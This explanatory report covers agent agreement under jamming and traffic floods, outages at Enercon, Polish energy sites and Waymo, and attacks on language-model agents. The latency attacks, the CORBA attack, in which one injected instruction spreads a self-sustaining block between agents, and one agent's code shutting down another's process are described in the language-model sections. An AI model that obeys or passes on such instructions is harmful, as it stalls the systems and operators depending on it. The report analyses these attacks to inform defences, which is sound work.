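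In simulations, six agents faced a jammer that was on about 80 percent of the time. They reached agreement after 3.85 time units in a run where the jammer switched on and off 7 times, and after 3.91 in a run where it did so 7,935 times. The share of time jammed made much more difference. Average agreement times were about 1.1 units with 20 percent jamming, 1.7 to 1.8 with 50 percent and 4.0 to 4.5 with 80 percent. Agreement time was roughly inversely proportional to the share of time without jamming.

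Random sending can also require more messages. The fixed-schedule method saves traffic because agents whose values are far apart wait longer before the next comparison. Cetinkaya and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, but did not test this. The agents would set the length of each interval from the difference between their values, then send at a random moment within it.

### Attackers with limited energy

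The limit on jamming duration can be understood as an energy budget for an attacker with limited power. The budget refills at a rate of ρ seconds of jamming per second, where ρ is the permitted share of jammed time (1/τ_d in the earlier formula). The attacker can save up a reserve of at most κ, so the longest uninterrupted burst is κ / (1 − ρ). In the simulations, ρ = 0.8 and κ = 0.2 time units, so the attacker can jam for up to one time unit without a break.

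Cetinkaya and colleagues also simulated an attacker who listens to the channel to make better use of the jamming budget. This jammer switches on at the start of every interval and switches off as soon as the last agent has sent. It blocked every message for the first 3.18 time units, more than 3,000 attempts by each agent. The group took 12.79 units to agree, about three times as long as under a jammer that ignored the traffic.

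When six agents each choose a random moment in an interval to send, the last one sends, on average, six sevenths of the way through. The attacker therefore has to jam about 86 percent of the time, but its budget refills only fast enough for 80 percent. The shortfall uses up the reserve of 0.2 in about 3.5 time units, which roughly explains the simulated value of 3.18.

The same calculation is less encouraging for small groups. The last of three agents sends, on average, three quarters of the way through the interval, so an attacker can block all three by jamming 75 percent of the time. That is less than the budget allows, so the reserve stays nearly full. The proof still holds, because a long enough series of late transmissions would exhaust any reserve. But here the reserve covers 200 whole intervals, and the wait for such a series would far exceed the life of any plant. An attacker interested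 in only one agent needs to jam only half the time on average. Small groups could force the attacker to jam for longer by sending several times per interval. If each of three agents sent four times, the last of the twelve messages would come, on average, 92 percent of the way through the interval, but traffic would quadruple.

An attacker who listens also has to react fast and recognise the agents' traffic. In the simulation, the jammer did both perfectly and always knew which message was the last.

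Limited energy is one of many assumptions that researchers make about attackers. *An overview on multi-agent consensus under adversarial attacks* (Ishii, Wang and Feng, 2022) sorts work on consensus by the type of attack. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes that overview as a comprehensive treatment of the attack models and the strategies against each. The 2024 survey concentrates on attackers who take control of some of the agents.

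### Jammed links and dishonest agents together

Liao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hostile agent. A malicious agent reports its true value to all its neighbours but does not update it by the agreed rule. A Byzantine agent may also send different values to different neighbours. Even a simple deviation can control the whole group. If the inspection agent keeps its value at 6 regardless of the values it receives, the averaging rule pulls the dispenser and assembly agents down to 6.

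Liao and colleagues consider it impractical to identify and exclude hostile agents in large systems because each agent would have to process too much information. The usual alternative is for each agent to ignore the most extreme values it receives. If an agent receives 6, 12, 13, 24 and 90 and expects at most one hostile neighbour, it can drop 6 and 90 and work with the range from 12 to 24. Any value in that range lies between the values of two honest neighbours, whichever neighbour is hostile.

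Jamming weakens this defence because it removes honest values as well. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Chen, Wen and Li, 2025) covers both threats together. Its agents can agree on several numbers at once, such as a position in a plane, by using a geometrical version of the rule of dropping extremes. If an agent expects at most F hostile neighbours and the value has d components, it needs at least (d + 1) · F + 1 neighbours. With one hostile neighbour, that means three neighbours for a single number and four for a position in a plane, but the agents in the three-station plant have only two each. The network must also have enough links between any two groups of agents.

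When jamming blocks a link, the agent keeps using the last value it received. Chen and colleagues argue that treating the missing value as zero, as others have done, would make the blocked neighbour look hostile and might push the number of hostile neighbours above what the method can tolerate. They prove that the honest agents approach agreement in the long run and that their values stay within their starting range, apart from small disturbances.

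Chen and colleagues' assumption about the jamming seems too weak for their conclusion. It limits only the total time in which at least one link is blocked, and the agents exchange values at fixed intervals, so a very brief burst at each exchange would block every message while using almost no jamming time. Senejohnny and colleagues introduced a limit on the number of bursts to rule out this case, and Cetinkaya and colleagues avoided it by having agents send at random times. Chen and colleagues would probably need one of these additions. According to a note in their manuscript, a journal rejected it in September 2024 and encouraged a revised submission, so the result should count as provisional.

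Even if the proof is sound, agreement within the starting range may not be enough. In the plate example, any common value between 6 and 24 would meet that condition, but the microgrid generators need to agree on 48 volts specifically. When Danzi and colleagues replaced missing messages with the last value received, the voltages were worse than when they discarded the incomplete round. The two systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that old values can be harmful where the correct answer matters.

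Chen and colleagues also extended the method to optimisation, where the agents jointly seek the solution with the lowest total cost. This requires the best solution to stay the same when any F agents are left out of the total. The group's best solution is then also a best solution for each agent. Stations with no best solution in common, such as a dispenser that runs most cheaply at 24 plates an hour and an inspector that runs most cheaply at 6, would not meet the condition.

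### How well the assumptions fit a plant

A battery limits how long a jammer can transmit, but a jammer can also run on mains power. Neither Senejohnny and colleagues nor Cetinkaya and colleagues measured how much jamming real attackers can sustain. Even a mains-powered jammer may not block communication continuously, because countermeasures such as spreading a signal over a wide band limit how much of the jamming is effective, and an attacker who transmits without pause is easier to detect and locate. But an attacker who wants to stop production once, at a particular moment, may not care about being found.

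Energy is an even weaker limit on floods, because the attacker can use other people's devices to send the traffic. A link also stays blocked after a flood ends, until the queue empties. The limits in the proofs therefore have to describe the time when messages fail to arrive, which a plant can measure at the receiver, rather than the time when the attacker is active.

Plant operators cannot know the limits of a future attack, but they can choose the attack they want to withstand and set the retry interval accordingly. The formula for Φ then gives a sensible waiting time. If a link has been silent for longer than Φ, either the attack exceeds the chosen limits or the neighbour has failed, and in both cases the agent should switch to its fallback.

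Whether the guaranteed wait is short enough depends on the process. A planning agent that can spare a minute could tolerate all three of the survivable patterns in the table. A motor controller that stops after 20 milliseconds without a new command could tolerate none of them, because even the 0.1-second retry interval is too long. Some processes also get worse while they wait. *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* notes that the state of certain systems can grow without limit within a finite time, so information has to arrive before then.

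The consensus proofs also model each agent as a number that changes at exactly the speed its rule sets, whereas a robot or a furnace has inertia. Senejohnny and colleagues leave more complex machines to future work. They also left delays out of the analysis, although they expect that it could include them. All the numerical results come from simulations, so they do not show how the rules would perform with real radios.

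Part of the argument still applies to agents that use a language model. Persistency of communication depends only on attempts to send, so it holds for a written task as much as for a number, if the whole message can get through in one short attempt. In the simulated factory, each tool call took about four seconds. If an agent retries a message only when its model next runs, one burst every five seconds already adds 4/5 = 0.8 to the sum, which must stay below 1, so the guarantee holds only if the jammer is on for less than 20 percent of the time. Ordinary software that retries ten times a second without running the model would reduce that term to 0.02. The second half of the proof does not transfer, because it requires every successful exchange to bring the agents' values measurably closer together, and nothing ensures that an exchange of sentences does this.

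## Installations and vehicle fleets that lost contact, 2022 to 2025

Operators and public bodies have published accounts of three large losses of contact. Such accounts can show how long people need to restore a real link and how much damage builds up in the meantime, which proofs and simulations cannot. In February 2022, an attack on a satellite network cut the manufacturer Enercon off from thousands of its wind turbines. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's driverless taxis to send more questions than their human helpers could answer in time. On 29 December, saboteurs cut Polish wind and solar farms off from the companies that run the regional grids and briefly stopped part of a heat plant.

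The turbines and the Polish plants are conventional automated machinery, not language-model agents. Waymo's cars are AI agents because they sense, decide and drive by themselves, but they were not working on a joint task. Only the satellite attack included a traffic flood.

| Event | What failed | What the machines did by themselves | What people could no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enercon turbines, 2022 | Satellite link to Enercon's service teams | Kept generating | Monitor the turbines remotely or reset them after a fault |
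| Waymo taxis, 2025 | Timely answers from remote staff | Crossed many junctions without traffic lights, stopped at others | Answer every car promptly or clear the road quickly |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Link to the regional grid operators | Kept generating | Monitor and control the farms remotely |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Controllers and network devices inside the plant | Steam turbine and water treatment shut down | Restart or reprogram the controllers without wiping them |

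### Wind turbines without their satellite link

Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network supplied broadband through modems on customers' premises. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes a flood of traffic and an act of sabotage on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began sending so much malicious traffic that many others struggled to stay online. When staff forced the malicious modems off the network, new ones took their place. From about 04:15, modems across much of Europe dropped out in large numbers for some 45 minutes, because an intruder had entered the network's management system and sent commands that overwrote part of their memory. Britain and its allies held Russia responsible, according to the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*.

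Viasat did not see the overwritten modems try to rejoin the network. Persistency of communication requires devices to keep retrying, so no limit on the length or frequency of a flood could have guaranteed that these modems would reconnect.

The flood also slowed the recovery. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports a 2023 conference talk in which Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, said that the servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes and could not respond to modems that needed to reconnect. The requests continued for several weeks. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, a report on the same talk, places the flood after the sabotage, while Viasat's written account dates the first malicious traffic more than an hour before the mass loss of modems. The flood may have come in several waves.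 Colaluca also mentioned later incidents involving the satellite's radio frequencies but gave no details, so it is unclear whether anyone jammed the signal.

Enercon's turbines were not the target, and Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on the service. According to Enercon's first statement, which the trade site Evwind reprinted, the outage affected 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. They kept running in automatic mode, in which each turbine regulates itself. The Record writes that the turbines malfunctioned, but Enercon says the outage affected only communication with its service teams. Grid operators still had their own access and could reduce the turbines' output if the grid required it.

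The turbines kept generating power in automatic mode, but the service teams could no longer see faults or reset a turbine remotely. Someone had to travel to each turbine that stopped, and the amount of work on site grew. For example, if one turbine in a hundred had needed a reset each day, the teams would have had to make 58 visits a day. Enercon gave no figure for lost output in its statements.

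Four days into the outage, Enercon said the exact cause was unknown, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022). The cause mattered for the repair because a link may recover by itself when a flood of traffic ends, but Enercon had to replace modems in the turbines or fit mobile connections.

On 22 March, 677 Enercon wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected 1,217 wind farms and over 95 percent of the affected turbines, according to its statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Viasat wrote that a factory reset could fully restore a modem, but it considered replacement the fastest remedy in many cases and had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems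 by the end of March.

Enercon said a key challenge was that many wind farms had no backup link. It prepared kits to add a mobile connection to existing turbines and recommended that customers plan for one in new projects.

### Polish farms that kept running and a heat plant that did not

CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer incident response teams, describes coordinated sabotage on 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather, in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. A second communications link would not have solved the problem in this case.

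Each farm feeds its electricity into the grid through a substation that usually has no staff. A device called a remote terminal unit reports the substation's state to the regional grid operator and carries out the operator's commands. The attackers broke into the substations' networks and damaged these units, some by loading corrupted software and others by deleting their files. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. Substations of this type commonly have a mobile connection, often as a backup, but it leads to the same remote terminal unit and would not have worked while the unit was out of action.

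The farms kept generating because the damaged units handled supervision, not electricity production. The national transmission operator reported no effect on the stability of the power system. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk of interruption, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the system at that time. An operator who cannot reach a farm also cannot order it to cut its output, which would matter more if many farms lost contact at once on a windy day with low demand.

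At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to destroy data on the company's computers, but security software detected and blocked the attempt. The January report therefore described an attack in which the energy sector lost communication and equipment, but no production. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, reported that attackers had also stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system on the same morning at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents.

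The attackers reached this plant from one of the wind farms. Both sites had devices on a private mobile network that the grid operator managed and used to exchange messages with the installations. A configuration error allowed any device on the network to contact any other, so the attackers could use a compromised router at the wind farm to reach a controller at the heat plant.

According to the plant's staff, the attackers stopped several PLCs and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. The plant could no longer generate heat and electricity together. The attackers also changed the settings of three network switches and seven devices that connect older equipment to the network, which made all ten unreachable.

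The operators reset the PLCs to their factory settings and loaded saved copies of the control programs. They began at about 7:30, but the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The reset erased the controllers' logs, which the manufacturer could not recover.

The wind turbines and the farms lost contact with their supervisors but kept the local control logic that ran them. At the heat plant, the attackers stopped the control logic, so the machines had no automatic mode to fall back on. The plant recovered quickly because it had copies of its programs and staff who could load them.

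The mobile network also complicates Enercon's advice to add a backup link, because an attacker may be able to use the second route too. CERT Polska recommends that plants treat private mobile networks as untrusted, block connections between devices that don't need to communicate, and allow only the traffic the link requires. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), which announced the August analysis, surveys found the same configuration to be common in Poland.

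### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that their choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that requests for confirmation spiked. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo's account does not mention a failure of the mobile network. The cars could still send requests, but there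 were too few staff to answer them quickly.

Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it has for each car, so the numbers in this example are invented. If 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute, twice the 20 a minute that the fleet normally sends in this example. If dark traffic lights raise the rate to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

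The power cut gave many cars the same reason to ask for help at once, so their requests did not arrive independently, unlike the messages in the broker's queue model. Staffing for an average day, even with a comfortable margin, would be inadequate in such an event. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

The city's figures show more disruption than Waymo's account does. In its report on a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, said that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The 1,500 stalled cars are hard to compare with the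 7,000 successful crossings, since one car may have crossed many junctions before it stopped.

Emergency crews also had trouble reaching the people at Waymo who could have told a car to move. Officials said the company took almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo attributed slow answers on its hotline for emergency services to the same surge in requests.

Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in stages. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they hesitate less at dark junctions. This should reduce the cars' requests to staff, but it also removes a human check from some decisions. At the hearing, Waymo said it had also introduced a system to prioritise urgent problems. It would not say when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

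A car that stops and waits for advice will not hit anything, but on a public road it can still cause harm by being in the way. Similarly, a station agent in a factory that pauses for an operator's confirmation could block a conveyor belt that other stations need. The problem was simpler for the turbines, since a turbine that keeps turning under its own control rarely obstructs its neighbours. Whether a machine should carry on or stop when it loses contact therefore depends on its surroundings as well as on the machine itself.

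### Attacks on cooperating AI agents in a plant

None of these events was a flooding or jamming attack on cooperating AI agents in a plant, and they don't show whether one has ever happened. There have probably been few such agents to attack, because Henkel and colleagues found only a handful of systems in or near operation.

An attack could also look like an ordinary fault. The smaller Polish heat plant was undergoing maintenance on the day of the sabotage, and its operator first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. It reported the outage for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the other incidents that day, then took more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. A flood of traffic that only slowed a group of agents would probably be even easier to mistake for a busy network or an overloaded language model. CERT Polska stresses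 that operators should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

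## Language-model agents and floods that exhaust computation, 2024 to 2026

A language-model agent can run out of computing time while its network is almost idle. A message broker does about the same small amount of work for every message it relays, so an attacker must send many messages to fill its queue. But a language model may need four seconds for one message and several minutes for the next, even if both are a single line.

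The difference comes from how these models write. They produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, until they produce a marker that ends the text. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ c · (tokens read + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

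where c is the cost per token. The sender has to transmit the tokens that the model reads. The other two terms depend on how the model interprets the message, so an attacker who can lengthen them gets a lot of computation for very little traffic.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares latency attacks with ordinary flooding. Filters against floods limit the number or size of messages, so a single well-formed attack message of normal size often passes them. The attack can reach the agent as a prompt, in a document it looks up, or in a message from another agent.

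### From sponge examples to reasoning models

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, designed inputs to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. On language models, these inputs often raised both by a factor of 30. Inputs of the same length can need different amounts of computation because, for example, a misspelt word may split into nearly twice as many tokens as the correct spelling. In the most extreme case, a 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from about one millisecond to six seconds. Image models slowed down much less.

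These results assumed no limit on how often the attacker could send requests. Shumailov and colleagues proposed that designers plan for a model's worst case instead of its average, and limit the computation any single input can use.

A 30-fold slowdown turns a 10-millisecond calculation into 0.3 seconds, which a planning agent would not notice, but it turns a four-second tool call into two minutes. Gu and colleagues argue that the size of the slowdown is not enough to predict a failure. The outcome also depends on how much time the system has to spare, whether a timeout cuts the computation short, whether delays accumulate, whether other tasks share the same hardware, and what the system does with a late answer.

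Liu and colleagues tested short, natural-looking attack requests on ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models wrote an average of about 19,000 tokens per answer, six to seven times as many as for ordinary requests. The multiple is smaller than in 2020, but reasoning models already write thousands of tokens for an ordinary request. Filters that checked both the request and the answer caught fewer than 2 percent of the attacks.

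At 50 tokens a second, 19,000 tokens take a little over six minutes, but the speed depends on the hardware. *EdgeAgent* (2026), which describes a way to run several agents on one small computer, reports a total of about 11 tokens a second. At that speed, the same 19,000 tokens would take nearly half an hour.

Suppose the example plant has an on-site model that handles one request at a time and takes four seconds for an ordinary call. A six-minute request takes as long as 90 ordinary calls, so ten such requests an hour would keep the model constantly busy. By comparison, the attacker in the earlier broker example needed 45 messages a second to cause serious delays. Many model servers process several requests at once, so a few long requests would slow the agents down before stopping them.

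In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, malicious requests made up 10 percent of the traffic to a shared model and took 64 percent of its computing time. If the 10 percent refers to the number of requests, malicious ones used on average about 16 times as much time as ordinary ones. Other users' requests went through at roughly half the normal rate, even though the server capped every response at about 32,000 tokens.

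### A block that spreads between agents

Some attacks keep an agent busy indefinitely. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA* (contagious recursive blocking attacks), call an agent blocked if it gives the same useless response in every turn from some point on. Their attack gives one agent a single instruction. The agent's response leads it to repeat itself in the next turn, so the block continues without more traffic from the attacker. The response also passes the instruction to the agent's neighbours, which become blocked and pass it on. In theory, the block eventually reaches every agent connected to the first, directly or through others.

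This kind of attack goes further than flooding or jamming because the attacker influences what the agents do. The attack succeeds if the agents just waste time, and an instruction to do that looks harmless, so safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection.

Zhou and colleagues tested groups of three, five and ten agents built with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source toolkits for multi-agent systems. The agents shared their chat histories and sent every message to the whole group. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each combination ten times, starting the attack at a randomly chosen agent.

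The attack blocked 63 to 100 percent of agents in groups of three and 30 to 92 percent in groups of ten, depending on the model and toolkit. In groups of ten, GPT-4o-mini was the most vulnerable model and GPT-3.5-turbo the least. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and toolkit, the attack blocked more agents than a simpler injected instruction from 2024 in the largest groups, those of ten (61 percent against 47), but slightly fewer in groups of three (80 against 83) and five (72 against 74).

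They then restricted which agents could talk to each other. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Network shape | Agents blocked by CORBA | Agents blocked by the simpler attack | Turns until CORBA reached its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, each agent linked to the next | 78–88% | 43–45% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Cycle, a chain closed into a ring | 85–98% | 47–57% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Tree, a branching hierarchy | 57–92% | 37–52% | 4.9–7.6 |
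| Star, all agents linked to one in the centre | 92–98% | 72–82% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Random links | 67–75% | 32–57% | 5.8–6.3 |

The star network was the most vulnerable and the quickest to block. No agent in a star is more than two steps from any other, while an instruction that enters at one end of a chain has to pass through every agent to reach the other end. A plant with an orchestrator has this star layout. Extra links help agents stay in contact and agree under jamming, but in this kind of attack they can help the block to spread.

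The measured shares are also lower than in the theory, where every connected agent becomes blocked. Language models sometimes ignore an instruction, and an agent that does so may protect the agents behind it.

Zhou and colleagues added a language-model monitor, but it stopped the attack less than a quarter of the time. They had asked it to look for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, so the result is weak evidence about how well a monitor would work if it checked whether the agents were making progress. A simple program could count repeated messages, although an attacker might evade it by varying the wording.

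The experiments used chat agents that did not control machines, and none of the models was newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash. It is unclear how well the attack would work on current models or on station agents limited to a short list of permitted operations.

A blocked agent also keeps sending messages on time, so a fallback triggered by a missing reply would never start. The orchestrator would have to detect that no plates are arriving even though replies are.

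### Waiting for the slowest of five agents

One slow agent can hold up the others without passing anything on to them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between event-driven designs, in which each agent acts when a message arrives, round-based designs, in which all agents act together, and asynchronous designs, in which each agent works at its own pace. In synchronous blocking, an orchestrator hands out tasks and waits for every answer before it continues, so each round takes as long as its slowest agent.

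Suppose an orchestrator manages five agents that work in parallel, each taking four seconds per task. A round takes four seconds, so a job of ten rounds takes 40 seconds. An attacker then keeps one agent permanently busy.

| Orchestrator's rule | Time for ten rounds with one agent blocked |
|---|---|
| Wait for every answer | Never finishes |
| Wait up to 30 seconds in every round | 300 seconds |
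| Wait up to 30 seconds once, then leave the agent out | 66 seconds |
| Wait up to 10 seconds once, then leave the agent out | 46 seconds |

*Gradientsys* (2025) describes a scheduler that gives each agent a time limit, such as 30 seconds for a web search, and records an error if the agent exceeds it. The scheduler can also avoid a frequently slow agent for the rest of the session.

A shorter time limit saves time under attack but causes more false alarms. If each answer independently has a 2 percent chance of exceeding the limit without an attack, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10 percent per round. The orchestrator would discard good work or leave out a healthy agent in about one round in ten.

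An attacker can also exploit an orchestrator that permanently excludes agents that time out. If the time limit is 30 seconds and the attacker blocks a different agent in each round, the orchestrator will have excluded all five agents after two and a half minutes, even though they may have recovered by then. It can avoid this by periodically retrying excluded agents.

In some jobs, the orchestrator can continue with four answers out of five. If each agent answers in time 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, all five answer in 95.1 percent of rounds, and at least four do in 99.9 percent. This works for a vote or an estimate, but not when one agent's task depends on another's, as inspecting a plate depends on assembling it. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant that divides commands among several agents, stops any agent that exceeds its time limit of at most 60 seconds. If an essential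 step fails, the assistant reports the steps queued behind it as not attempted.

The failures are also unlikely to be independent. When all five agents use the same model, one six-minute request can delay every answer and make all five time limits expire together. When a time limit expires, it has to cancel the computation as well as end the agent's wait. Otherwise the model keeps working on an unused answer, and every retry adds another request.

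Designers can reduce the damage by letting other agents work while one waits. In a test of *EdgeAgent* with three agents on one computer, a call to an outside tool stalled one agent for 53 seconds and left the hardware idle. When waiting agents released the hardware to the others, the run took 238 seconds instead of 286. *Held While Waiting* (2026) examines a similar problem on cloud platforms, which keep resources reserved for agent sessions that are only waiting for a model's answer.

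Agents may also deadlock, waiting for each other in a circle. For example, the assembly agent may wait for a plate from the dispenser, the dispenser for the inspection agent to clear the belt, and the inspection agent for a finished plate from assembly. *SyncPlan* (2026) keeps a graph of which agent is waiting for which and searches it for such circles. Waiting longer will never resolve a deadlock, so the plan must change. If the graph shows a long wait but no circle, an agent is slow or out of contact, and a time limit is the right remedy.

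### Lost connections in seven agent frameworks

In *Achilles Heel of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a central program calls agents on other companies' servers. They tested seven frameworks, but not all seven in every experiment.

One experiment was labeled "denial of service" but involved no flood. A hostile agent returned code that would shut down a running process, and the researchers recorded whether the framework ran it. For safety, the target was a harmless process started for the test. Reflexion and AutoGen ran the code every time, and CrewAI ran it in 41 percent of cases. These frameworks ran code from other agents without checking it. Checking the code first would prevent this attack but would not help against flooding.

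Two other experiments more closely reproduce the effects of a flood. In the first, Zhang and colleagues delayed every call to an agent. The time to finish a programming task grew in proportion to the delay, and fastest in Camel and AgentVerse, which make the most calls. This agrees with the earlier estimate of how network delay lengthens the time an order takes in the example plant.

In the second, an agent disconnected partway through a task and returned after a set number of failed calls. The researchers reported the worst of three runs. Camel, which had no procedure for failed calls, completed none of its tasks unless the disconnection came very late. ChatDev and AgentVerse both retried after each failure, but AgentVerse continued with an empty answer once it ran out of attempts. Both completed some tasks in most settings, and both completed every task when the retry limit exceeded the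 number of failed calls in the longest disconnection.

Persistency of communication rests on the same principle, but the experiment measured interruptions in calls, not seconds. A program that retries without pausing could use up eleven attempts within a second, so a one-minute outage would still make it fail.

### A monitoring agent under replayed attack traffic

Ordinary floods can also exhaust computation, especially if the agent's job is to examine network traffic. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built an agent that captures network packets, measures delay and loss, uses a language model to interpret unusual patterns, and updates a dashboard. They replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service tool five times, at 10,000 packets a second, on the machine that ran the agent.

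The dashboard normally received new measurements (telemetry) every seven to eight seconds. During the replay, the interval grew by about five or six seconds, to more than 13. The paper gives conflicting figures for this slowdown. One is a delay of five to 13 seconds, which seems to mix the extra wait with the new interval. Another is a roughly 13-fold increase, which would mean more than a minute and a half between updates. Timestamps in the agent's printed log are about 12 seconds apart, which supports the smaller increase.

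The agent's reaction may have added to the load. The log shows that it detected an anomaly and began capturing another 32 seconds of traffic for analysis. An agent that investigates every suspicious event in more depth adds to its workload when it has the least spare capacity.

Zambare and colleagues used one recording at one speed and did not report how much the results varied between iterations. They also did not separate the delay caused by the language model from the delay caused by capturing packets, which would have slowed a conventional monitoring program too. The test used only one machine, so it cannot show how a late report affects other agents. A five-second delay could matter to an agent that has to isolate a flooded part of the network, though it hardly matters to a person watching a dashboard.

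### Attack time when the attack is a valid message

The limits in the proofs about jamming apply to the time that links are blocked. A valid message that overloads a model blocks no link, so it counts as zero attack time. The guarantee that messages get through still holds, but it is of little use because it also covers the attacker's message.

The limits on a jammer become useful again if the plant counts the time when the model cannot answer. Two caps can then serve as those limits. A cap on computation per request limits how long each interruption lasts, and a cap on requests per sender limits how often interruptions start.

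Suppose the server stops every request after 30 seconds and accepts one request a minute from an untrusted source. That source can keep the model busy at most half the time. If the orchestrator retries every second, the sum from the proofs is 0.5 + 1/60, or about 0.52. This is below 1, and the formula for Φ gives a longest wait of about 35 seconds. Without the 30-second limit, one six-minute request every minute would require six times the computation the model can supply.

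This calculation assumes that the model handles one request at a time, rejects others while it is busy, and faces a single hostile source. Ten compromised sensors that each stay within the limits could together request five times the available computing time, so the plant would also need to reserve some capacity for the orchestrator.

The cap must limit the work that enters a computationally heavy stage. Gu and colleagues note that capping the results that leave the stage does not limit the computation. By the same reasoning, limiting the length of a model's final answer does not help if the model can write unlimited reasoning first. A station agent that only chooses the next operation could work with far fewer than the 32,000 tokens allowed in Liu and colleagues' simulation. However, a tight cap may cut the model off during an unusual fault, when longer reasoning is justified.

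Neither cap is enough against a block that sustains itself. A single message could leave an agent blocked forever, with every turn short enough to pass the cap on computation. Software outside the model therefore has to end the block, for example by clearing the agent's conversation after a fixed number of turns without progress. A neighbour that is still blocked could then pass the instruction on again, so the plant may have to clear all its agents and their shared history at once. This would also erase the agents' record of orders in progress, which they would have to rebuild from the PLCs and sensors before resuming work. Zhou and colleagues did not test such a reset.

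## What the 2025 review of AI agents in industrial automation found and tested

In *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation*, Shrestha, Banda and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on agents in industry and then simulated attacks on language-model agents in a smart factory. They name denial of service and jamming as one of four groups of threats, along with manipulated inputs, unpredictable behaviour, and the extra entry points and privacy risks of connected factories.

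### From 339 records to 46 studies

The search returned 339 records from four databases, 213 of them from SpringerLink. Removing duplicates and unsuitable records left 224, and screening by title, abstract and other criteria left 61. The reviewers then dropped 15, mostly for having no direct link to industry, and kept 46.

The search terms covered security, threats, AI agents and factories or robots, but not "denial of service", "jamming" or "availability". The search could therefore find a study of jammed robots only through a more general word. The reference list contains an overview of the proofs about coordination under attack, but no work by De Persis, Tesi, Senejohnny or Cetinkaya.

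Few of the 46 studies deal mainly with agentic AI, but the article's counts are inconsistent. One sentence gives the number of studies with a strong focus on the subject first as four and then as 20, and the counts in that sentence add up to 47. If four is correct, fewer than one in ten studies has a strong focus, but if the two figures refer to different degrees of strong focus, the share is about half.

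The selection criteria partly explain the low share. They count any autonomous, self-learning or multi-agent system as agentic AI, so a study of robots that follow fixed rules can qualify. They also exclude papers that do not address cybersecurity, yet two of the 46 included studies (4.3 percent) do not discuss it.

Some references do not fit the claims they are cited for. Shrestha and colleagues cite four works for the finding that agents with language models are open to prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in their input. But one is a 2008 article on groups of agents that follow a leader, and another is a 2013 paper on the best way to jam a noisy channel. The reference numbers may have shifted during editing, which would also explain why the section on jamming does not cite the jamming paper.

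### Blocked channels, lost agents and 5G

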